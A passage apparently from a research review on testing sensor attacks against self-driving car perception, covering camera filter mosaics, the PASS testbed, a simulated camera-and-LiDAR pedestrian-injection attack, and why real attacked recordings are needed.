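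A cheap camera also can't represent every vehicle camera. The testbed uses the common mosaic of red, green and blue filters, while many vehicle cameras replace some of these with clear filters. In those cameras, a lost row would mix up different values, so the stripe might not be purple and might affect the network differently. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence that accounts for the filter mosaic.

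Other open tools cover the later stages of driving. Shen and colleagues designed PASS, a platform that combines simulation with real vehicles so that researchers can test an attack on a whole driving system. When they used it to test attacks on stop-sign detection, the results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the complete system.

Simulations usually assume the effect of an attack, so they can't show that an attacker could produce it. Khan and colleagues, for example, proposed an attack on a camera and a LiDAR scanner at once. To simulate it, they pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a street photograph and added matching points to the laser scan. The network reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, but they acknowledge that they did not show that real lasers could create both effects. The test may not even show that the two effects worked together, because the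 network they name, PointPillars, normally uses only LiDAR points.

Researchers still need real recordings to find out which effects an attacker can produce, how often they occur and whether a defence trained on simulated images works on real attacks. A small set can be useful, and 100 attacked photographs of still scenes, at 96 seconds each, would take less than three hours. With clean photographs of the same scenes, a tester could measure the damage to a segmentation network's output and compare it with the simulator's prediction.
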